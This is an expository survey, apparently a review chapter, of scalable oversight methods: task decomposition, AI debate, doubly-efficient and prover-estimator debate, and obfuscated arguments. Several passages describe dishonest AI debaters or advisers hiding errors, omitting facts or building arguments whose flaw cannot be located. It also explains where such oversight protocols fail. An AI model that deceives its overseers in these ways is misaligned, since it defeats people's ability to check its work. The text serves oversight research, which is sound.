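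The task is easier when researchers decide in advance how to split it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model learns to summarise sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Training starts at the lowest level, and the models trained there help people supervise the levels above. The paper describes this as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and it was an early sign that the method can work on tasks longer than a puzzle. But fixed splits can lose context too. The first summary may leave out a detail in chapter 2 that matters only because of the ending, and a person who sees only the summaries will not know it is missing.

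### Letting the model split the question

A language model can now split a long inference into parts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and people recruited online. They collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts, and whether somebody in a transcript is being deceptive. In a method they call subtask delegation, the model splits each question into parts (about nine on average), answers each part, and gives a confidence level for each answer. People answer the parts where the model's confidence is below 80% and may correct the others. The model then combines the answers into a final one.

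Xu and colleagues used the method only on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, and report results for 122 of them. On those 122, the model alone was right 37.7% of the time and people without help were right 28.4% of the time. Delegation raised accuracy by 25 points on the QuALITY stories, 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 points on factual questions that require searching. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on GPQA, and every delegated answer was wrong on the three sets of questions about deception. Across the full test set, where the model answered everything else alone, the gain was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

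These figures rest on few questions, since the 122 came from eight sources. It is also unclear how much people contributed. On the stories, only 0.5% of the parts went to a person, so the gain probably came mostly from the model working through its own smaller questions.

The failure on deception is the most informative result. The model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening advice. None of them was about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered every one correctly without addressing the original question.

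### Proofs that already come in steps

Checking step by step should work best in mathematics, where an author has already divided the argument into steps. Researchers often test a checker by asking it to find the first faulty step. *FaithSieve* (2026) reports how often the checker finds that step as exact accuracy, separately from binary accuracy, which counts only whether the checker's verdict was right.

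Measuring how well evaluators check individual steps takes a lot of expert work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used more than 500 hours of human labour to mark the steps of solutions that leading models had written for recent, difficult problems. They tested 29 automatic checkers. A few stood out, but among the rest, models that anyone can download did worse than proprietary ones. Newer models have come out since.

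It is also unclear what makes a single step wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reprints this benchmark's instructions to models, which count a step as incorrect if it rests on an earlier error. Step 31 of the fifty-step derivation divides by zero, so under this rule every later step that depends on it is also incorrect, even if it follows from the step before it. A checker who sees only two neighbouring steps cannot apply the rule.

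Ought's judges answered the narrower question of whether a step follows if what it relies on is true. This is easier to answer in isolation, but the checker still needs everything the step relies on. A checker who sees only steps 30 and 31 might let the division pass. If she also has a list of what the derivation has established so far, including that *x* equals *y*, she will see the problem immediately. So whoever splits the derivation must either know that the line from step 6 is relevant and pass it on, or pass on everything.

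*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests a cautious form of step-by-step checking, in which a step passes only if a model can fill in the reasoning behind it. The test used 21 research-level proofs, ten of which experts had judged invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole found the errors in eight of those ten, so checking step by step could have caught at most two more. The step-by-step checker also could not verify three of the valid proofs.

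Software can check each step with near certainty if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, but translating ordinary mathematical writing into Lean is difficult. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that does this and reports results for 137 proofs that people wrote in user studies. The system very rarely accepted a proof that was wrong or incomplete. But of the 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete. A user whose proof fails must work out whether the fault is in the mathematics or in the translation.

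### Whether people can split hard problems

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that decomposition will fail as a general method because people are bad at splitting problems, which he said should be obvious to anyone who has worked in a company. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract works with a lawyer who knows contract law, and they usually write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law would. Companies would profit greatly from a general solution to such problems, but they haven't found one.

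Wentworth accepts that some work splits well, such as production-line work, and he is more hopeful about mathematics. But overseeing advanced AI would involve many kinds of problems, and a single one that nobody can split might spoil the result. An engineer who agreed with him gave an example of why splits fail. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and only somebody who understands both will think of it.

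Christiano and colleagues had already answered part of this in 2018. They argue that a team of copies does not have to be efficient, because if ten copies do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their combined answer. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers or office politics to distract them. In response to Wentworth, others added that developers have to work out how to divide the work well only once, because every copy can follow the same method, whereas a company has to teach each new employee.

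Wentworth found this last point persuasive, but thought its supporters should test it on people now. He also doubted that it is enough for everyone to be trying to help. In a very large tree, each person passes some messages upwards and drops others, so messages that sound convincing will travel further, whether or not they are true.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether splitting a task takes less skill than doing it. Christiano and colleagues say it does, and they are clearly right about their puzzles. In the relay and in the questions about deception, splitting the task was a large part of the difficulty. Both experiments had obvious weaknesses, such as inexperienced players in the relay and a small model in the deception experiment, so they don't show that better splits are impossible.

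Most of Wentworth's examples are about producing something, but oversight often requires only checking it. Checking should be easier to split, because the author of a proof or program has already divided it into parts. However, an AI system trying to get a wrong answer accepted can divide it in a way that hides the error. In the delivery system where one component sends weights in pounds and another reads them as kilograms, both components pass when inspected separately. To find the error, the evaluator or an opponent has to ask how the parts fit together.

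### When nobody can answer the smallest question

Even a perfect split leaves small questions that somebody has to answer. In the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used, the smallest questions always received correct answers automatically, but an evaluator with a knowledge gap has no automatic source of correct answers.

An evaluator can easily split the treatment plan with meropenem and valproate into questions about whether the antibiotic works against this infection, whether the patient is allergic to it, and whether it interacts with anything she takes. An evaluator who has never heard of the interaction cannot answer the last question. Splitting that question further makes it harder to answer, because fewer people know whether meropenem changes how valproate moves out of red blood cells than know whether the two drugs interact.

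The same problem may explain the poor results on GPQA, where people without scientific training sometimes had to answer pieces of graduate-level science questions. It also appears in the research-level proofs. The errors that the whole-proof reader missed were false mathematical statements written in a rigorous style, and the model did not know the mathematics well enough to reject them. A checker without that knowledge could still accept such a statement when it is isolated in its own step.

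Splitting a question into smaller ones can still help an evaluator find out which fact she lacks. "Is this plan safe?" is hard to look up, while "does meropenem interact with valproate?" takes one search or one call to a pharmacist. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people did well on factual questions they could settle with a single search. But whoever splits the question must already know that drugs can interact.

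Barnes mentions a kind of knowledge that may not break down into small questions. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the examples the model saw in training. To check that it did, a judge would have to go through the training data, which she can't do every time such a rule comes up.

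## How does theory separate missing information from limited computation?

Missing information and limited computation are hard to separate in experiments, because people and models that know little about a subject usually reason less well about it too. Theorists can separate them exactly in a mathematical model. They can describe one judge who reasons perfectly but lacks a fact and another who has every fact but little time to think, then work out how debaters could help each. The results are precise, but they depend on strong assumptions about what the judge already knows.

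### Two unreadable reports

Suppose an evaluator receives an encrypted report on whether a treatment plan is safe. She knows the encryption method but not the key, which is a string of 128 ones and zeros. In principle, she could try every key. If the report is more than a few lines long, almost certainly only one key will turn it into readable text, so she already has all the information she needs to decrypt it. But a computer that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

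The sender of a second report encrypted it with a random key as long as the report, a method called the one-time pad. Trying every key would not reveal the report, even with unlimited time, because the keys produce every possible text of that length. A seven-letter encrypted message, for example, decrypts to "approve" with one key and "decline" with another.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured information by how much it reduces the uncertainty of an ideal observer, who draws every conclusion the evidence allows. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. By Shannon's measure, the first report gives the evaluator almost all the information and the second gives her almost none, though in practice she can read neither.

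A colleague could solve the problem in both cases by giving her the key, so supplying the missing fact does not distinguish the two reports. Computation could replace that fact only for the first report, which makes the first an extreme reasoning gap and the second a pure knowledge gap.

### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. It starts from a set *V* of the prediction methods available to her. Each method *f* looks at the evidence *x* and gives a probability to every possible answer *y*. Her penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer, and her uncertainty is the average penalty she pays when she uses the best method in the set:

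*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = minimum over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*).

Somebody who gives 50% to each of two answers pays 1 bit, and somebody who is certain and right pays nothing. Michael and colleagues scored their debate judges with the same logarithm. **Predictive V-information** is the amount by which the evidence lowers the observer's uncertainty:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | no evidence) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

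Suppose half of all plans are safe and each report shows whether its plan is safe. With the encrypted report, the evaluator can do no better than assign 50% to each verdict. Her average penalty stays at 1 bit, so the report gives her no usable information. Now suppose somebody decrypts the report, and she assigns 90% to the verdict she thinks it supports and is right 90% of the time. Her average penalty falls to 0.47 bits, so the report gives her 0.53 bits of usable information.

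Decrypting a message creates usable information. But by Shannon's measure, no computation on a message can increase what an ideal observer can learn from it, because she could have done the computation herself. This difference also explains how a critic can help a judge who has every fact. A faulty program already determines which inputs break it, so a critic who names one adds no information in Shannon's sense, but the judge can now see the fault.

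If *V* contains every possible method, the measure is the same as Shannon's. We can therefore split an evaluator's uncertainty into two parts:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) + [*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)].

The first term is the uncertainty that an ideal observer with the same evidence would still have, which comes from missing information. The bracket is the extra uncertainty from limited computation. It is never negative, because having more methods to choose from can't make the best one worse. The next table splits the evaluator's uncertainty in the examples into these two parts.

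| What the evaluator has | Missing information | Limited computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report encrypted with a one-time pad | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Report encrypted with a 128-bit key | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Decrypted report that she reads correctly 90% of the time | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

*V* is hard to choose. When *V* is a type of machine-learning model, researchers can train models of that type on examples and estimate the measure from how well the models predict. But nobody can list the methods available to a doctor with ten minutes to spare. The definition also assumes that the observer uses her best method and can always ignore the evidence, so usable information is never negative. Real evaluators can do worse with evidence than without it. The judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies would have scored better by ignoring the consultant.

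Researchers are still working on measures of this kind. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It started from the rules and saw no human games. The rules determine which moves are best, so by Shannon's measure the program learned almost nothing.

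### When the judge lacks only facts

Economists have a separate set of models for missing information, called disclosure games. In these games, people who hold evidence choose how much of it to show a decision-maker. They can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose an independent laboratory has scored a company's diagnostic tool from 1 to 10, and the company can either show buyers the score or stay silent. If buyers assume that a silent company's tool is average, at 5.5, every company with a score of 6 or more will show its score. Buyers who realise this will expect a silent company to have a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 will also show theirs. The argument repeats until only a company with the lowest score has nothing to gain by showing it. Buyers therefore learn every score, even though companies are free to stay silent and competitors reveal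 nothing.

This works only if buyers know that the certificate exists, know what the company wants, and draw the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker this sophisticated and well informed may not need competition between interested parties. When she is less so, competition generally doesn't bring out all the relevant information, but it can make up for what she doesn't know if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

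For example, suppose one AI system gains if a doctor approves a treatment plan that combines meropenem with valproate, and another gains if she rejects it. Both can read the patient's records and the medical literature, and can show her any line but not change it. The second system will show her the line about the interaction between the two drugs. She doesn't need to know to ask about it, or to notice that the first system left it out.

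Competitors can share a reason to leave out the same information. Two companies that sell different carbapenem antibiotics compete for the same hospital's business, but neither will mention that carbapenems interact with valproate, because the interaction affects both products. Two AI advisers could both omit the interaction if each is trying to get the doctor to accept a plan that includes a carbapenem.

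The judge may also lack time to see all the evidence. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask which rules of debate give an uninformed listener the best chance of reaching the right conclusion. Suppose there are five considerations, each equally likely to favour either side, and the right decision is the one most of them favour. The listener can look at only two. If she sides with a debater whenever he shows her two considerations in his favour, she will be wrong in the 10 of 32 possible cases where exactly two favour him.

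The evaluator can do better by sorting the five considerations into a group of two and a group of three, and requiring the debater to show two in his favour from the same group. A debater with at least three in his favour can always do this. A debater with exactly two can do it in only 4 of the 10 possible cases, so the evaluator is now wrong in 4 of the 32 cases overall. If the debater instead shows one consideration and his opponent can reply with another, a well-designed rule reduces the number of wrong cases to three.

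Disclosure games describe the hidden-text experiments fairly well, because in those experiments a program checked the quotations, the debaters wanted opposite verdicts, and the judge would have understood any passage she saw. But the games leave out the reasoning gap by assuming that a listener who sees a piece of evidence knows what it means and how much it should count. They also require evidence that she can check. As Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate*, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin.

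### When the judge lacks only computing power

Irving and colleagues' main theoretical result concerns a judge who has the whole question but cannot do the computation needed to answer it. The result uses complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If the number of steps instead doubles with every added character, the computation soon becomes impossible to carry out.

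The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. For example, it takes some work to find out whether 10,403 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, but if somebody suggests 101 and 103, one multiplication confirms that it is. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it includes much more, though nobody has proved this.

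The next table shows what a polynomial-time judge can decide with different amounts of help from debaters who play perfectly.

| What the debaters contribute | What the judge can decide | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Questions she can answer herself | P |
| One debater offers a proof | Questions with proofs she can check | NP |
| One offers a proof and the other replies | Questions with proofs that survive every reply | The next level up |
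| They take turns for many rounds | Questions that need little memory but any amount of time | PSPACE |

The last row is surprising. Suppose a computer with 300 bits of memory runs a program and answers "yes". Its memory can be in only 2³⁰⁰ states, and if it returned to an earlier state it would repeat itself forever. It must therefore finish within 2³⁰⁰ steps, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

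Alice says that the answer is "yes" and writes down the state of the memory halfway through the computation. If the answer is really "no", either the starting state doesn't lead to her midpoint or her midpoint doesn't lead to "yes". Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice writes down the state in the middle of that half. After 300 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice is telling the truth, she can give the true state every time, and Bob will never find a false half. The judge reads about 90,000 bits in total and checks one step, although the full computation is too long for anyone to run.

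Nobody could play Alice either, since she has to know the state of the memory after 2²⁹⁹ steps. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also treat the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as a hypothesis that experiments have to test.

The argument also has trouble with chance events. If Alice simulates a hundred coin tosses and reports heads every time, the overall result is almost impossible, but Bob cannot point to any one toss as false because each is plausible on its own.

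In 2018, Irving and colleagues couldn't test debate with systems that reason better than people, since few existed. They suggested giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, so that the debaters would have an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning. In their small test, two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9%. Later hidden-text experiments took the same approach, so their successes support the economists' models of disclosure more directly than they support the PSPACE result, which is about a judge who already has the information.

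### Treating human judgement as a black box

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces the all-powerful debaters with more realistic ones. Its example is a researcher who wants an AI system to review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. She instructs it to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, and the review may need thousands of such judgements.

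The model represents human judgement as an **oracle**, which answers any yes-or-no question in one step without showing how it reached the answer. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people. The judge can query the oracle directly, which means asking real people, but the aim is to do this as rarely as possible.

When people always answer a given question the same way, the method is simple. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her predictions of what people would say. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking the oracle at most one question, however long the task is. An honest debater needs little more computing time than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the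 honest debater and the judge.

People often disagree, so Alice may have to predict probabilities instead. Suppose she says three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with Alice's figure. As with the coin tosses, Alice must be kept from choosing convenient outcomes, so each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to decide the outcome of that step. The outcome is random as long as at least one debater picks randomly.

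The number of people the judge must ask depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors in the individual steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If *K* is 1, shifting every predicted probability by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most about one point. If any one of 10,000 judgements could overturn the result, *K* can be close to 10,000. The number of people needed grows with the square of *K*, so the method saves nothing once *K* reaches about the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 in this example.

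The number of questions can be fixed and still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge collects about 20 million human answers on the disputed step even if *K* is 1. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would accept a weaker guarantee. For example, about 72 people are enough to measure a share near three-quarters to within ten percentage points.

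### Whether the judge needs a second debater

This model needs two debaters because it includes an oracle. In ordinary computation, a judge can check a very long calculation by questioning a single untrusted system, using methods that exploit the mathematical structure of each step. The oracle is a black box, with no known structure to exploit. If the result depends on every answer the oracle gave, a single system can change one answer, and the judge has to check them all to be sure of finding it. With two debaters, the opponent can point to the changed answer.

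Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate's need for two equally able systems, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic. They show that one system is enough when the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. The system first commits to all its answers, so it can't change them later, and the judge then checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, then 60 random checks of a wrong result have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer.

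A review of a hundred caffeine studies may well be robust, since one misjudged study rarely changes the conclusion. The treatment plan is not robust, because an AI system can answer 999 questions about it correctly and still get the one about meropenem and valproate wrong. Checking 60 answers at random would find that error only 6% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people or rephrasing the question. Like voting on the steps of an argument, this does little when most people have never heard of the interaction.

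### Why 23 bits can be enough

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, in the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

Their main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single place in it. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

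Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if a plan is unsafe. Gate 1 is an AND gate that outputs 1 if the patient takes both meropenem and valproate. Gate 2 is an OR gate that outputs 1 if gate 1 does or if the patient is allergic to a drug in the plan. The patient takes both drugs and has no allergies, and Alice claims the plan is safe. She must therefore write 0 for gate 2, which requires her to write 0 for gate 1 as well. But both of gate 1's inputs are 1, so its output should be 1. Bob points to gate 1, and the judge sees the error.

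The general result is that the judge needs to read at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

To prove it, suppose that Alice claims the output is 0 and Bob claims it is 1. Alice writes down a value for every gate. Bob then writes the number of one gate, which takes log₂(number of gates) bits. The judge reads Bob's number and three more bits, which are Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If an input comes from the question, the judge reads it there, so Alice can't misreport it. Bob wins if Alice's value doesn't follow from the two inputs, or if he chose the final gate and she wrote 1 there. Otherwise, Alice wins.

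If the true output is 0, Alice can write the true value of every gate. Each value then follows from its inputs and the final one is 0, so Bob loses whichever gate he picks.

Now suppose the true output is 1. If Alice writes 1 for the final gate, Bob points to it and wins. If she writes 0, at least one of her values is false. Bob can list the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed into it, then point to the first one with a false value. Its inputs are correct because they come from the question or from earlier gates, so the false value can't follow from them and Bob wins. Whoever is right can therefore always win.

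A circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, requires 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Twenty of those bits only identify the single gate that the judge has to check.

In the paper's formal definition, the debaters do not know the input, but in a later passage both of them see it. The proof requires them to see it, because otherwise Alice could not compute the value of each gate.

The judge's own reasoning is also a computation, so the debaters can do that for her too. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, Alice can write out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob can point to one that is wrong. This leads to the paper's main theorem:

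PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

DQC(*f*) is the debate query complexity of the problem *f*, and O(log *n*) means at most a constant multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with advice, which is extra text of polynomial length that may depend on the input's length but not on its content. By the theorem, the problems in PSPACE/poly are exactly those that a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits.

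The other half of the proof starts from a judge who reads only a few bits, say *m*, and chooses each one after seeing the previous ones. The bits she could possibly read occupy fewer than 2ᵐ positions in the question and the debate.

When *m* is at most a fixed multiple of log *n*, the judge could look at only polynomially many places. The debaters can skip every round she could never look at, and a polynomial-length table, given as advice, can list what she does in each case.

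The same counting gives a lower limit. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach all *n* of them, so she needs to read at least log₂ *n* bits. For a question of a million bits, that is 20. About 20 bits are enough for such a question only when the judge's reasoning takes a small circuit, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that they are enough however complex the problem is. For a circuit of *n*³ gates, their formula gives 63 bits, which is still very few.

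The theorem counts only what the judge reads. Alice may have to write an enormous transcript, and both debaters have unlimited computing power. The model has no oracle, and the judge knows the whole circuit in advance. Each step is a fixed logical operation on two bits.

### What the judge must already know

The theorem guarantees that the judge gets the right output from her circuit, but it does not guarantee that the circuit is the right one. In the two-gate example, gate 1 is there because somebody knew that meropenem and valproate interact. An evaluator who had never heard of the interaction would use a circuit that checks only for allergies. Alice would fill it in correctly, Bob would have no false gate to point to, and the debate would approve a dangerous plan.

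Adding an oracle doesn't remove this problem. Doubly-efficient debate is designed to reproduce the verdict people would reach if they could judge every step. If those people believe something false, an honest debater will predict the false answer and win.

Mistakes by the judge also matter more in a debate than her average accuracy suggests. Suppose she would judge 98% of a transcript's 1,000 steps correctly. If her mistakes are random, she has a 98% chance of being right about the step Bob picks. But if she is always wrong about the same 20 steps, a dishonest Bob can pick a correct step that she will reject, and a dishonest Alice can put her false claim where the judge will accept it. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

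The judge must also understand the final question. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debate ends with a short inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can see that the conclusion follows, provided both debaters accept the premises. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

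The judge in that example doesn't need to know what the terms mean, because each term keeps the same meaning throughout. In the dispute over selling a house for £1, the debaters disagreed about what "sufficient" means, and the form of their arguments could not settle that.

Finally, doubly-efficient debate needs a transcript that is short enough for a debater to write and whose steps people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this requirement may not be met. When an AI system relies on the kind of rule of thumb that Barnes mentions, a version of its reasoning that people could check might be as long as its training data. If the length of the checkable version grows as the fifth power of the length of the system's own reasoning, 1,000 steps become 10¹⁵.

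The debaters could instead argue about the short version and break down only the parts they dispute. But then both may know that some part is wrong without knowing which one. A later method, prover-estimator debate, is meant to solve this problem.

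## What happens when nobody can find the false step?

Debate depends on an opponent who can point to the false step. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report that people defending wrong answers could often write arguments in which the opponent could not find the false step, despite knowing that the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call these **obfuscated arguments**.

### Debates about physics

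The debaters argued about physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

At first, some dishonest debaters dodged questions, and others made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. To stop the dodging, Barnes and Christiano made both sides state their claims explicitly. The debate then moved to one of these claims, which the debaters split into further claims, until they reached something the judge could decide. To stop debaters from choosing their meaning later, the rules let an opponent question one of the speaker's teammates, who had not seen the rest of the debate. These changes dealt with both problems, but obfuscated arguments still worked.

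One question was about a ball on a string attached to a pole. In the usual version of this puzzle, the ball circles the pole on a frictionless table while the string winds around the pole, and the question is whether the ball speeds up as the string gets shorter. The ball's speed stays the same, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion and so can't add or remove energy. Many people say the ball speeds up, because a spinning skater speeds up when she pulls in her arms.

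Suppose a dishonest debater defends the answer "it speeds up" by describing the motion as it would look to somebody turning with the string, who would see several extra forces acting on the ball. She then makes twenty claims about how large these forces are at different moments. One claim is wrong, and she may not know which. The honest debater has a good reason, based on energy, to reject her conclusion, but it doesn't address any particular claim. To find the wrong one, he would have to redo her calculation, and whenever he challenges a claim, she can split it into twenty more.

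An honest debater who cannot find the false step can at best say that each claim has about a 5% chance of being wrong. A commenter on *Debate update* noticed that the honest debater in the real ball-and-pole debate had given the probabilities of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose *F* is false and neither debater knows whether some other statement *A* is true. The dishonest debater claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. One of these claims must be false, because together they would prove *F*, but which one depends on *A*. She can split each claim the same way, using other statements that nobody present can settle. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

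A judge who refused to accept arguments this long would often reject honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over a single claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If an opponent gives each of 30 independent claims a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold is only 29%. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is sound, and another who says there is an error somewhere.

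### A number that cannot be prime

Later papers usually illustrate the problem with prime numbers. If *p* is an odd prime, then 2 raised to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 10,403, the remainder is 9,296, so 10,403 is not prime. The calculation takes 13 squarings and a few doublings, and it reveals no factors. Computers use a refined version called the Miller–Rabin test, which also catches the few non-prime numbers that pass the simpler test.

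A dishonest debater can still argue that 10,403 is prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which for 10,403 is just under 102. She claims that 10,403 has no factor from 2 to 51 and none from 52 to 101. Her opponent has to say which claim is false, and she then splits the range he picks in half.

With a number this small, the opponent can try all 100 candidates and find 101. But RSA-2048, which Barnes and Christiano use, has 617 digits, and its makers chose it to be hard to factor. The argument then halves the set of candidates about a thousand times. If the opponent picks a half at random each time, his chance of finding a factor is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If he could reliably pick the right half, he could factor the number, and much of the world's encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. Yet both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test and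 be practically certain that the argument contains an error.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one means little. They saw no such simple way to discredit the obfuscated arguments in the physics debates.

### A reasoning gap that the debaters share

The judge can check any single step of these arguments. Dividing 10,403 by 101 is quick, and so is the equivalent division for RSA-2048 on a computer. But she doesn't know which step is false. One number, a factor of RSA-2048, would correct her verdict, and no expert or website can supply it. Her gap is still one of reasoning rather than knowledge, because RSA-2048 determines its own factors and an ideal observer would need no further information. The debaters have the same gap.

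The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study probably helped by doing a long search and leaving the judge a short check. Critics can't do this for an obfuscated argument, because the search for the false step is too long for them as well. Breaking the argument into small questions does not help either, because almost every small question has an answer that supports the false conclusion.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

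*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the opponent only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false one. The first version (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) had an error in its main theorem, which three new co-authors found and fixed. In the corrected version, a debate goes as follows.

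1. The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability then produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
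4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance determines whether the original claim would then be true. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. When the subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's verdict.

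Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the person's verdict counts most.

Suppose Alice claims that 10,403 is prime, and pretend that the number is too large for her or Bob to factor. Bob runs the remainder test and puts the probability that it is prime at 0, so Alice misses the first reward. She splits the numbers from 2 to 101 into ten blocks of ten and claims, for each block, that it contains no factor. Bob believes that exactly one block contains a factor but has no idea which, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his first estimate, because the number isn't prime if even one of the claims is false.

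Alice now has to pick a block and say in which direction Bob is wrong. If she says that 90% is too low, and the next step settles whether the block contains a factor, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she says that 90% is too high, the average is also 0. She can average more than 0 only if she knows something about where the factor is, and the theory assumes that Bob can then work it out as well. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to name the right block himself and would usually have failed.

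### What the stability condition demands

The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. He could give a true claim a low probability and spread the error across the subclaims so that no single estimate looks wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be **stable**. An argument has stability *ρ* if an error of at most *ε* in each subclaim's probability causes an error of at most *ρ* × *ε* in the conclusion's probability, so a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

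For example, suppose Alice claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If he picks them at random, his estimate for each favourable study is off by 25%, but the conclusion is completely wrong. So *ρ* is 1/0.25, or 4.

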